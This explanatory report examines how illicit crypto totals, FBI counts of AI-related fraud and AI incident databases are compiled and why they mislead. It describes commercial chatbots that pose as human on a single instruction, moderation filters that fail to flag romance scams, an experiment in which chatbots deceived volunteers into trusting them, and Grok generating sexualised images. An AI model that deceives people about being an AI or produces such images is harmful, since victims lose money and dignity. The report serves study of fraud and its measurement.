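A sanctions total can also rise when nobody has changed their behaviour. Suppose an exchange handles $5 billion every year and the US sanctions it one January. That year's illicit total goes up by $5 billion, even if the exchange's customers make the same payments as before. TRM says new sanctions and better attribution explain most of its 2025 increase. For example, leaked messages from inside A7 helped TRM identify a group of addresses with at least $56 billion in volume. But A7A5 was a fairly new token whose use grew quickly, so some of the increase was real.

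TRM takes a narrower approach to Iran. It counted about $580 million of the country's roughly $10 billion in crypto activity as illicit in 2025, or 5.9%. If it had treated all of that activity as sanctioned, Iran's contribution would have been about 17 times as large.

The ledger, which has no counterpart in investigations of AI harms, is most useful when investigators can combine it with other records. Two exchanges registered in Britain, Zedcex and Zedxion, had overlapping directors and virtual office addresses, and filed accounts as dormant companies. TRM connected their wallets to addresses that Israel had identified as property of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It concluded that the two were a single business that had handled close to $1 billion in Guard-linked payments between 2023 and 2025.

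### Old years keep growing

The upward revisions to earlier years' totals have been enormous.

| Estimate | First figure | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2022 | $20.6 billion | $39.6 billion | +92% |
| Chainalysis, 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | +90% |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2–59 billion | +40–44% |
| TRM Labs, 2024 | at least $45 billion | $64.5 billion | +43% |

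The FTX claims probably account for nearly half of the 2022 revision. For 2023, Chainalysis attributes much of the growth to organisations that sell services to other criminals, such as vendors on the Cambodian-run marketplace Huione Guarantee.

News reports disagree about Chainalysis's revised total for 2024. Torpey, in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*, gives $57.2 billion and reports a 162% rise to $154 billion, but the rise from $57.2 billion would be 169%. A 162% rise implies a 2024 total of about $58.8 billion, which is more consistent with the rest of what Chainalysis announced.

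Chainalysis's revisions turned an apparent fall in illicit flows in 2024 into a rise. Its first estimate for 2024 was 11% below its total for 2023, although the company warned that the drop would probably disappear. It expected the 2024 figure to pass $51 billion, which proved too cautious. The revised total is at least 24% above the 2023 figure it published in 2025. Flare's *From Dirty Crypto to Clean Money* quotes TRM's first total for 2024. TRM has since raised that total substantially, but it is still well below TRM's $73.3 billion for 2023. The two leading companies therefore disagree about whether illicit flows rose or fell in 2024.

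### One theft, three wallets

Suppose a scammer steals $10,000 in stablecoins. The money goes to the scammer's wallet, then to a money-laundering network, and finally to a sanctioned exchange. Analysts have labelled all three wallets as illicit. If they counted every transfer into these wallets, this one theft would add $30,000 to the total.

TRM avoids most double counting by counting what criminals take in and leaving out the laundering that follows. It counts a $10,000 scam payment when the money reaches the scammer, but not when it moves to a laundering network. Double counting is harder to avoid if the money then reaches a sanctioned exchange, because TRM also counts payments to sanctioned entities, and the exchange receives honest customers' deposits as well as stolen money. To exclude the $10,000 there, TRM would have to recognise it as money it had already counted. TRM's stated rule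 suggests a total of $10,000, but TRM doesn't explain in its report how it separates the two kinds of deposit.

Chainalysis's method is harder to reconstruct. Its illicit total for 2024 included $10.8 billion received by "illicit-actor organisations", some of which sell laundering services. In the introduction to its 2025 report, Chainalysis explains which internal transfers it removes when it measures overall crypto activity, but not whether it counts stolen money again when the money reaches a launderer. A $10,000 theft could therefore add $10,000, $20,000 or more to the total.

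If the scammer owned all three wallets, both companies would try to exclude the later transfers from their totals. A mistake in grouping the addresses could still cause $10,000 to be counted as $30,000. This is one way a total that misses many addresses can also be too high in places.

### The laundering business

Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion on blockchains in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Adding this to the $154 billion would count much of the same money twice.

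Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the $82 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). They advertise on the messaging app Telegram. They rely on "guarantee" platforms, marketplaces that hold money until both sides have done what they promised, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. This lets a scam gang hire a launderer it has never met. The launderers use private brokers, casinos and people who lend out their bank accounts to turn the crypto into ordinary money.

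TRM puts the volume of Chinese-language escrow and underground banking services at more than $103 billion, over six times Chainalysis's figure. A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites both estimates. Chainalysis estimates how much illicit money the networks laundered, while TRM's figure covers the volume of a wider group of services. The Chainalysis definition is better for measuring how much illicit money passed through these networks, although its figure depends on recognising the money as illicit.

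The trail on the public ledger often ends with brokers. TRM describes how these brokers take stolen crypto from North Korean hackers and settle the debt outside the blockchain. If a broker in one city receives $1 million in stablecoins and an associate in another city hands over the equivalent in cash, the ledger records only the stablecoin transfer.

### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock or steal a victim's files so that they can demand payment. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments to ransomware gangs in 2025, roughly 0.5 per cent of its illicit total. People and organisations paid this money under threat, unlike most of the money in the sanctions figure.

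The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* compares payments of $820 million in 2025 with $892 million in 2024. But the 2024 figure began at $813 million and grew as Chainalysis identified more payments. The company expects the 2025 figure to grow in the same way, to $900 million. If it does, payments will have risen by about 1%. A decline since 2023 seems more certain, because Chainalysis put payments that year at $1.25 billion.

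Counts of ransomware attacks are less reliable than payment figures, because payments leave evidence that is harder for gangs to fake. The Record reports that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 and only 28% of victims paid. Researchers often count attacks using the websites where gangs name their victims, and gangs have reasons to exaggerate. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future told Chainalysis that as many as 68% of the victims posted by one gang, LockBit, were repeated or made up.

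Ransom payments also don't measure most of the harm to victims who refuse to pay. A dental clinic that turns patients away for two weeks and then restores its files from a backup adds nothing to Chainalysis's total.

### What share of crypto is illicit?

Defenders of crypto often respond to large illicit totals by pointing out that they are a small percentage of all activity. For 2024, Chainalysis first estimated that share at 0.14%, while TRM now puts it at 1.3%, more than nine times as much. Dividing each company's illicit total by its percentage implies total activity of about $29 trillion for Chainalysis and about $5 trillion for TRM. TRM's illicit total was only 1.6 times as large as Chainalysis's, so most of the gap between the percentages comes from how much total activity each company counted.

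A larger denominator can also produce an apparent improvement. Chainalysis reported that the illicit share fell from 0.61% in 2023 to 0.14% in 2024, but its illicit total fell by only 11%. Dividing each year's illicit total by its share suggests that the activity in the denominator nearly quadrupled from about $7.6 trillion, in a year when the company also changed its definition of that activity.

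TRM Labs argues that total blockchain volume is a poor denominator for the illicit share because automated traders can send the same money back and forth all day. Its new denominator focuses on known services and wallets, which leaves out fake trades and transfers within exchanges, but also some genuine payments between individuals. TRM has also added a measure that compares illicit receipts with all the money leaving exchanges and similar businesses, reasoning that criminals need money they can spend. TRM reports that, by this measure, the illicit share fell from 6.0% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2025.

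TRM's second measure seems more informative for a bank or regulator deciding how closely to watch withdrawals, although it counts money twice if someone withdraws, deposits and withdraws it again. None of these percentages measures harm. If legitimate trading doubled next year and illicit activity stayed the same, the illicit share would fall by nearly half.

The companies that publish these figures have a financial interest in them. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) describes Chainalysis as a private firm that serves governments and crypto companies. Police are more likely to buy tracing software if crypto crime looks like a serious threat, while crypto companies prefer it to look rare. Publishing a record total alongside a tiny percentage suits both groups. This is a reason to check the methods, but it doesn't prove that anyone has distorted the numbers,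 and the test against seized records found very few false labels. Transparency International U.S. sensibly treats the estimates as "directional rather than definitive".

Marrinan is more worried about how others use these figures. He complains that the industry picks out the low percentages to argue that crypto crime barely exists, and that crypto kiosk operators have taken even his own heavily qualified work out of context.

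### A much higher estimate for bitcoin

Foley and colleagues estimated that 46% of bitcoin transactions were illegal. Their data ran from bitcoin's launch in January 2009 to April 2017, a period when online drug markets were among its best-known uses. They put the illegal activity at about $76 billion a year, close to the size of the American and European markets for illegal drugs.

Foley and colleagues tried to estimate how many criminals used bitcoin beyond those already known. They began with users they could identify from police seizures and a few other sources. For example, the FBI seized bitcoin from Silk Road, an online drug market, and the US government later sold it at public auction. The researchers could find those sales on the blockchain and trace the bitcoin back to its previous owners.

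They then used two methods to find similar users. The first was based on who paid whom. People who trade illegal goods often deal with each other repeatedly, so an algorithm could divide bitcoin users into two communities, one centred on the known offenders. The second relied on behaviour that predicted illegal trading, such as using services that hide where coins came from, or being active when more drug markets were open. It also corrected for the fact that police don't catch a random sample of offenders.

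The 46% figure is a share of the number of transactions. Illegal users made many small transactions, so their share of the dollar value was 23%. Foley and colleagues wanted to measure trade in goods and services, so they also excluded 88.4 million transactions involving exchanges from the denominator, which left 302.8 million. If those exchange transactions were included and all of them were legal, the illegal share of transactions would fall to about 36%, which is still far higher than any share the tracing companies report.

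The main weakness of these methods is that they infer guilt from association and behaviour. Someone who hides payments from a violent former partner may look much like someone who hides them from the police. The academic estimate of $76 billion is also hard to reconcile with later counts of drug sales. Chainalysis found about $2 billion going to online drug markets and similar sites in 2024, and TRM Labs' *Report Teaser* put the income of such markets at more than $1.7 billion. Both figures omit privacy tokens and unidentified sellers, and the academic estimate covers more than drugs, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap. Much of the academic paper's analysis also counts each payment for both sender and receiver, so its dollar figure may overstate what buyers spent.

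The tracing companies' figures are more useful for tracking known criminals, and the academic study makes a better case that known criminals are only a fraction of the total. But its 46% is a historical estimate for bitcoin alone. Foley and colleagues found that the illegal share was already falling from 2016 as more people bought bitcoin as an investment, though the amount of illegal trade kept growing.

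They also left open how much of that trade was new. Bitcoin let people order drugs from strangers abroad and receive them by post, which might have led them to buy more. But if a customer would otherwise have bought the same drugs from a street dealer, bitcoin changed how the sale took place without adding to the amount sold. Answering that question would require records of the street trade, where buyers usually pay in cash.

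## AI-assisted fraud and its overlap with crypto fraud

The gangs that run crypto investment scams also use AI. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

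By contrast, only about 2% of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI. Both figures can be right. AI's role in fraud is much harder to measure than crypto's, because people nearly always know when they are paying in bitcoin but can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the warm, fluent message they received.

### What AI changes in a scam

Scam workers have long copied their messages from scripts, and chatbots now let them adapt the script to each victim. According to the interviews, workers paste in a rough draft and ask the chatbot to rewrite it in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional. They also paste in the victim's latest messages and ask for a reply, or ask it to translate their own words into languages such as Spanish or Arabic. The workers still read the output and send it themselves.

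The scammers' next step would be to have software hold the conversations. The FBI warns that investment scammers can quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that, because of AI, staffing no longer limits these scams.

People inside the compounds said some gangs were testing whether one worker could use a chatbot to answer several victims at once, but such experiments came up in fewer than 35% of the interviews. Nobody described a fully automated scam. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. That could change quickly if AI prices fall or police raids make the compounds riskier to run. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did the early chatting that software could most easily take over,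 and senior staff stepped in when it was time to get the money.

AI companies' safeguards would probably not stop romance-baiting scams. Gressel and colleagues found that commercial models would pose as human after a single instruction not to reveal that they were AI. They also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used moderation filters, which flagged none of them. Asking a lonely person about their day is harmless in itself, so a filter that looks for threats or sexual content has nothing to detect.

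A victim who has been chatting with an attractive stranger for weeks will eventually ask for a video call. The scammer can now take that call using face-swapping software, which replaces his face with the one in the photographs. Synthetic images, video or voices, including short "verification" calls of this kind, came up in at least three quarters of the 34 interviews.

Scammers need only a recording of a person's voice to clone it. They use cloned voices to make distress calls like the one to the retired bookkeeper, and to pose as executives and request payments.

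Celebrity deepfakes are more like advertisements, because thousands of people can see the same video and those who respond have already shown some interest in investing. In the fake Elon Musk investment videos, a scammer typically takes real footage of Musk, adds a cloned voice and alters the mouth to match. The fake Musk recommends a trading platform or promises to double any crypto that viewers send to an address. The doubling scam predates these videos. In 2020, hackers took over the real Twitter accounts of Musk and other celebrities and used them to make the same promise about bitcoin.

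### The Arup video call

The best-known corporate case involved Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction", supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, according to CFO Dive. He had doubts at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. He was the only real person on the call. Police said the scammers had made the fakes from video and audio on YouTube, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported.

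The employee sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). The money went to five Hong Kong bank accounts, so the scammers didn't need crypto to collect it, although they may have used crypto later to move it.

Criminals were stealing from companies with fake emails long before they could fake a video call, and most still use that method. But the Arup case is better evidence than most that AI made a difference, because the employee was suspicious of the first message and might well have checked with London if there had been no call.

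### The FBI's first count

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893.3 million. The last two columns of the table compare the average loss in complaints that mentioned AI with the average in all other complaints about the same crime.

| FBI complaints, 2025 | Mention AI | Losses | Share of that crime's losses | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, AI not mentioned |
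|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% | $40,000 | $20,000 |

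Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses. Distress scams account for just over $5 million. Business email compromise is a small category, with 135 complainants, so a single large case can change its total a great deal. Arup alone lost about 85% as much as all 135 combined.

The employment figure leaves out the main danger, which is that fraudulent applicants could get into a company's computer network. Some applicants for remote jobs disguise their voices in online interviews, and interviewers have noticed lip movements that don't match the words or coughs that are heard but not seen. The FBI believes these applicants usually want network access, so the harm may not appear as a loss in the complaint.

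In these figures, the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)", and as cryptocurrency-related if it "contains some reference to virtual currency". Neither label requires that the technology caused the loss, or even that the criminal used it.

### Too low and too high

The AI figure leaves out victims who didn't realize that AI was used to deceive them. The FBI suspects there are many, because investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total, while complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $632 million. That gap is weak evidence by itself, since the other scams might not have involved AI. The interviews from the compounds are better evidence. If workers in these gangs routinely use ChatGPT, then 7% of investment losses and 2% of romance losses are probably far too low as estimates of how often AI is involved.

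But the same figure includes losses that AI had little or nothing to do with. Suppose a man sends $80,000 to a fake platform because its website promises returns from an "AI trading bot". The bot doesn't exist, and a person typed every message he received. If his complaint mentions the bot, all $80,000 can go into the AI total. So can the loss of someone who wrongly suspects that a caller's voice was synthetic, or who mentions asking a chatbot whether a website was genuine. When AI did help, the FBI counts the whole loss, including whatever the scammer would have taken without it.

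Press reports have tended to cover only the first problem. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", which would be right only if every mention of AI reflected real use of it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI's test doesn't confirm that AI was used. The FBI itself once refers to email compromise scams "involving AI", although its definition requires only a reference to AI.

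Other organisations have published much higher figures. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) attributes $14 billion in crypto losses to impersonation scams that used AI, but Chainalysis's $14 billion figure covers crypto scams of every kind, with or without AI. The summary also reports a 1,400% surge in cases, whereas Burns Koven said the money flowing to impersonation scams had grown by that percentage.

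INTERPOL (2026) has linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa, whereas 2% of complaints to the FBI were linked to AI. A difference that large more likely comes from how AI involvement was judged than from criminals in Africa using AI more. "Linked" can cover anything from a translated email to a cloned voice, and investigators can recognise tools that victims never see.

The FBI has no AI figures for earlier years, so there is no trend to report yet. Next year's count will probably rise as people become quicker to suspect AI, even if scammers use it no more than they do now.

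### Most AI losses are also crypto losses

A complaint like the bookkeeper's counts towards both the AI total and the crypto total. The FBI reports this overlap in both its AI tables and its crypto tables. The two figures differ, though they should match because both count complaints that mention AI and crypto.

| Complaints that mention both, 2025 | From the AI tables | From the crypto tables |
|---|---|---|
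| Complaints | 7,623 | 8,712 |
| Losses | $658.7 million | $741.6 million |
| Share of AI-related losses | 74% | 83% |
| Share of crypto-related losses | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| AI-related losses with no mention of crypto | $234.6 million | $151.7 million |
| Combined AI and crypto losses, each counted once | $11.60 billion | $11.52 billion |

The tables differ by 1,089 complaints and about $83 million. The FBI doesn't explain the difference, but it notes that its labels and loss figures can change as analysts review complaints, so it may have compiled the tables on different dates. Nothing in the tables shows which is better.

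AI-related losses of $893.3 million and crypto-related losses of $11.37 billion add up to $12.26 billion, but that sum counts the overlap twice. Subtracting the overlap once gives a combined total of $11.60 billion with the smaller overlap or $11.52 billion with the larger one, only 1% to 2% more than the crypto losses alone.

Between 74% and 83% of the losses reported in AI-related complaints came from complaints that were also crypto-related, but at least 93% of crypto losses came from complaints that didn't mention AI.

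Crypto figures in a larger share of the losses from AI-related complaints than of the complaints themselves. Between 34% and 39% of the complaints mentioned crypto, and their average loss was about $86,000, compared with between $11,000 and $16,000 for the rest. Many of the rest concern harassment or extortion, in which victims may lose little or no money and still suffer badly.

Older people lost the most here too. Complainants aged 60 and over reported $352.5 million in AI-related losses, 39% of the total, and their average loss was about $112,000. One would expect this if most of the losses came from the same investment scams that dominate the crypto figures.

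One large theft could noticeably change the total for AI-related losses with no mention of crypto. If a company had reported a loss the size of Arup's to the FBI in 2025, that total would have risen by between 11% and 17%. AI losses were mostly crypto losses in the 2025 complaints, but they might not be in a year with several large corporate cases.

### Rows that don't add up

The AI tables also don't match the headline totals. Each complaint has one crime type, which analysts must choose before they can add the AI label, so the 26 rows should add up to 22,364 complaints. They add up to 13,496, which leaves out 8,868 complaints, or 40% of the total. The losses in the tables add up to $798.6 million, about $95 million less than the headline figure.

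A missing category can't easily explain the shortfall, because the table includes every crime type in the FBI's main list, even "Other". The rows of the main list also add up to less than the FBI's totals, covering 768,452 of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.30 billion of $20.88 billion in losses. The crypto table is missing about 10% of complaints and 1.5% of losses. Perhaps many complaints never receive a usable crime type, but the FBI's stated rule for descriptors seems to exclude that.

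The AI complaints missing from the table have an average loss of about $10,700, far below the average for investment fraud, so their absence affects complaint counts much more than loss totals. Even if none of the missing losses came from investment fraud, it would still account for 71% of AI-related losses. But any estimate of the share of AI complaints involving romance scams or extortion would be unreliable, because two in five AI complaints have no row in the table.

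### Do scammers who buy AI earn more?

These totals don't show how much less victims would have lost if scammers had no AI. The averages in the FBI's table don't show this either. Victims of investment fraud lost more on average when their complaints mentioned AI, but victims of romance and tech support scams lost less. People who lose $500,000 may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

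The most widely repeated evidence comes from Chainalysis, which can see when a scam's crypto wallet pays a known seller of AI tools. Many of these sellers are Chinese-language vendors on Telegram who offer face-swapping software, deepfakes and chatbots. Burns Koven told the Senate committee that scams that made such payments took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams that didn't. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518 for the others, and they received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89.

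Burns Koven concludes that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. That may be true, but the comparison would look much the same if large gangs simply bought more tools. A gang of 300 workers has more money for software than a gang of three, and it would receive more transfers each day even without AI.

Other figures in the same testimony support this explanation. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. The most likely reason is that large organisations nearly always buy these tools and small-time scammers rarely do. If the ratios measured the effect of the tools themselves, a scammer earning $1,000 could buy a phishing kit and expect to earn $688,000.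 Differences in who uses AI probably explain at least part of its ratio too.

The gap in average revenue that Chainalysis found between gangs that buy AI and those that don't could arise entirely because large gangs are more likely to buy it. In a made-up example, large gangs take $5 million each and small ones $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 60% of the gangs that buy AI are large, their average is $3.2 million. If only 5% of the others are large, their average is $725,000. The gap between these averages is almost exactly the one Chainalysis found.

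Analysts are also more likely to link a large operation to an AI vendor, because it makes more payments from more addresses. But Burns Koven points out that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. Their scams are counted in the group without visible links, which would make any real benefit from AI look smaller. The published averages don't show which of these opposing errors is larger.

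A better test would follow the same gangs over time. Chainalysis can date each payment, so it could compare a gang's revenue in the months before and after its first purchase from an AI vendor, then compare that change with the change in revenue at gangs of similar size that bought no AI. This would control for gang size, although a gang might still buy AI while it was expanding for other reasons.

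Others have reported the figure without the caveats. The Next Web describes the result as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them", although Chainalysis compared different operations and didn't measure how many people they approached. In a press release, INTERPOL (2026) states as a general finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. It cites no source there for the figure, which matches Chainalysis's ratio. If the figure came from Chainalysis, the press release presents revenue as profit and treats a difference between two groups of scams as a general effect of AI.

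### An experiment with 22 people

Gressel and colleagues avoided the problem of gang size by running an experiment. They asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners every day for a week, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other was software built on two commercial AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers didn't know this until the end. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks.

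The researchers designed the software to seem human. It broke long answers into short messages, added typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. It kept summaries of earlier days so it could ask about things the volunteer had mentioned, and it sent a friendly message if the conversation went quiet.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the 22 volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages, and one described it as "almost addictive".

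This is direct evidence that software can win trust over several days, which is the slowest part of an investment scam. It is weaker evidence that software can persuade people to hand over money, because installing a free app is a much smaller step than emptying a pension account. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other.

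The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice, and that those in forced labour have a desperate reason to succeed. Real scammers also have ChatGPT to help them, so a gang might gain less from replacing them with software than the experiment suggests. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do at least as well.

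### What AI might add to the losses

The Chainalysis ratio gives a generous estimate of how much AI adds to fraud losses. If AI really multiplied a scam's takings by 4.5, it would be responsible for $3,500 of every $4,500 stolen, or 78%. That would be about $695 million of the FBI's $893 million. If AI raised takings by only 10%, it would be responsible for about $81 million, and the available evidence can't rule out either figure.

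Both calculations assume that AI matters only in scams where the victim mentioned it, but the interviews suggest that it matters in others too. If AI helped in every crypto investment scam and raised the takings by 10%, it would be responsible for roughly $660 million of the $7.2 billion in reported losses. That is more than all the investment losses in complaints that mentioned AI.

AI could also change these scams without changing how much victims lose. If a gang replaced half its trafficked workers with software and stole the same amount, its profits might rise and fewer people might be held in the compounds. Neither change would show up in the FBI's total or any other count of fraud losses.

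## AI incident databases and misuse that takes no money

When a student makes a fake nude image of a classmate, nobody loses money, so the case doesn't appear in fraud totals or on the blockchain. The public usually learns of such cases from news reports, which several organisations collect. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor publish records that people use to count incidents. A project at MIT uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity.

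### How the collections work

Anyone can send a news report to the AI Incident Database through a form on its website. An editor then decides whether the report implicates an AI system in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors give each new incident a number and file later reports about it under that number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes two further categories. An "issue" is a problem that could cause harm but has not yet done so. A "variant" repeats a known incident, with the same cause, the same system and a similar harm, so it belongs under the original number.

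A few people collect most of the database's reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Most submitters had sent in a single report, while a handful had sent in hundreds each. The most active were current or former editors.

The OECD uses software to compile its AI incident monitor. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups concern AI. One language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels each of the rest as an incident, a hazard or neither. An incident must involve harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or legal duties, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The software then labels each article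 separately and gives the group the most common label. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event matches any of the ten most similar entries already in the monitor. The OECD does not verify the articles.

The MIT tracker takes its entries from the AI Incident Database, so it has no criteria of its own for what counts as an incident. Language models read the reports and label each entry by how serious the harm was, whether anyone intended it, and how risky the system would be under the EU's AI Act.

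These labels require judgment, and experts often disagree about them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two reviewers independently labelled ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final, negotiated ratings at least that well, but this is a low standard. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model matched the human level on every kind of label. They had used the same ten incidents to write the new instructions, so the model may do less well on others.

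The share of incidents that the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies as high-risk under the EU AI Act has fallen from 35% in an earlier version to 26% now. The mix of incidents may have changed, or the software may label them differently, or both.

### One event in three collections

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photos of women by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them. Grok posted the altered images in public replies. One target was a musician in Rio de Janeiro who had shared a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. Some of the images showed children. X limited image generation to paying users on January 9, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Five days later, X announced that Grok would stop editing images of real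 people to put them in revealing clothing.

The AI Incident Database covers the event in one entry, *Incident 1329*, with 29 reports. Editors were still adding to it in July 2026, when a British lawmaker who is suing xAI over fake images of her asked for a court order against the chatbot. They gave a separate incident number to the sexualised images of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis.

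The OECD's monitor has at least eleven entries on the same event, dated January 2 to 23. The rule that closes an event to new articles after four days explains some of the repetition, and a few entries cover separate developments, such as Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok. But the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), both dated January 23, are nearly identical. Both report about 3 million images, including 23,000 of children, so the matching step apparently failed.

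The monitor's machine-written explanations also differ on who was at fault. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors, Prompting Global Outcry* (2026) describes a failure of Grok's content filter, while its *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers Global Backlash* (2026) describes malicious use. Both descriptions are fair, since users asked for the images and xAI's safeguards failed to block them.

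The AI Incident Database also displays machine-generated labels based on MIT's categories. These labels put the Grok event under "exposure to toxic content" and list AI, rather than a person, as the main cause. Because MIT has a separate category for malicious actors and misuse, a researcher who used these labels to count misuse cases would miss one of the largest on record.

| Collection | Who or what decides | Test for an incident | The Grok images |
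|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | One main entry with 29 reports |
| OECD monitor | Language models | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | At least 11 entries in January 2026 |
| MIT tracker | The first database's editors choose the entries, and language models label them | None of its own | One main entry, with toxic content as its machine-made label |

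### Why the counts move

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed under 100 until 2022. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025. Both counts could be correct, because editors keep adding incidents to past years and the total depends on when someone counts. Tracing companies likewise keep adding to past years' crypto totals.

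Editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, compared with 109 in the three months before. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns readers not to treat these batches as a measure of how often harm occurs. For example, 14 of the 25 political entries in the May to July batch concern Kosovo because reports of AI-generated videos around its election prompted him to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases.

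The previous batch had 16 political entries, so the category appears to have grown by more than half. Without the Kosovo entries, it would have shrunk to 11. That comparison is also imperfect, because Atherton's previous *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes similar searches of Balkan news. The latest batch also includes much older events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021 and an earthquake warning system that failed to alert millions of people in Turkey in 2023.

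A single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one person or thousands. Incident 1566 concerns a man in the Indian city of Indore who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord, a chat service, reportedly banned by mistake because its moderation software misjudged harmless images. Incident 1236 covers an entire investment fraud, Quantum AI, which according to the database dates back to about 2020 and spans many countries. A fake video of Ireland's prime minister promoting Quantum AI is listed as a separate incident.

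Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of counting repeated harms. A popular chatbot that makes the same mistake for one user in ten thousand could harm thousands of people in nearly the same way, and journalists will write about only a few of them. Grouping the repeats as variants keeps the list manageable, but further victims of a known problem may then add nothing to the count.

The number of entries depends roughly on three things: how many harmful events occur, what share of them the press covers, and what share of those the editors add. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful events in a year, journalists cover 2% of them, and editors add half of those, so the database gains 100 entries. If journalists cover 3% instead, it gains 150, with no increase in harm. The count can also fall while harm grows, because a fifth deepfake scandal at a school is less newsworthy than the first. The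 55% rise in 2025 probably reflects some real growth, since people used AI tools much more, but the database alone can't show how much.

A survey of businesses offers a rough check, because it doesn't depend on journalists. In the results Stanford HAI cites, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. So the problem didn't spread to more businesses, but those affected seem to have had more incidents. The survey wouldn't cover misuse outside businesses, such as classmates making fake images of a teenager.

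The OECD's numbers are larger and harder to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that the OECD counted a record 435 incidents in January 2026, against a six-month average of 326. Duplicate entries for the Grok event may have inflated the record a little, but ten duplicates would account for less than a tenth of the difference. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older events, which is a bigger problem for long-term trends.

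Some of the monitor's entries cover many events rather than one. One is the OECD entry built on Chainalysis's $14 billion estimate for crypto scams. Another, the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), summarises a survey in which 59.2% of respondents reported AI-driven attempts to trick their staff. Each adds one to the total, just as a single cloned-voice call would.

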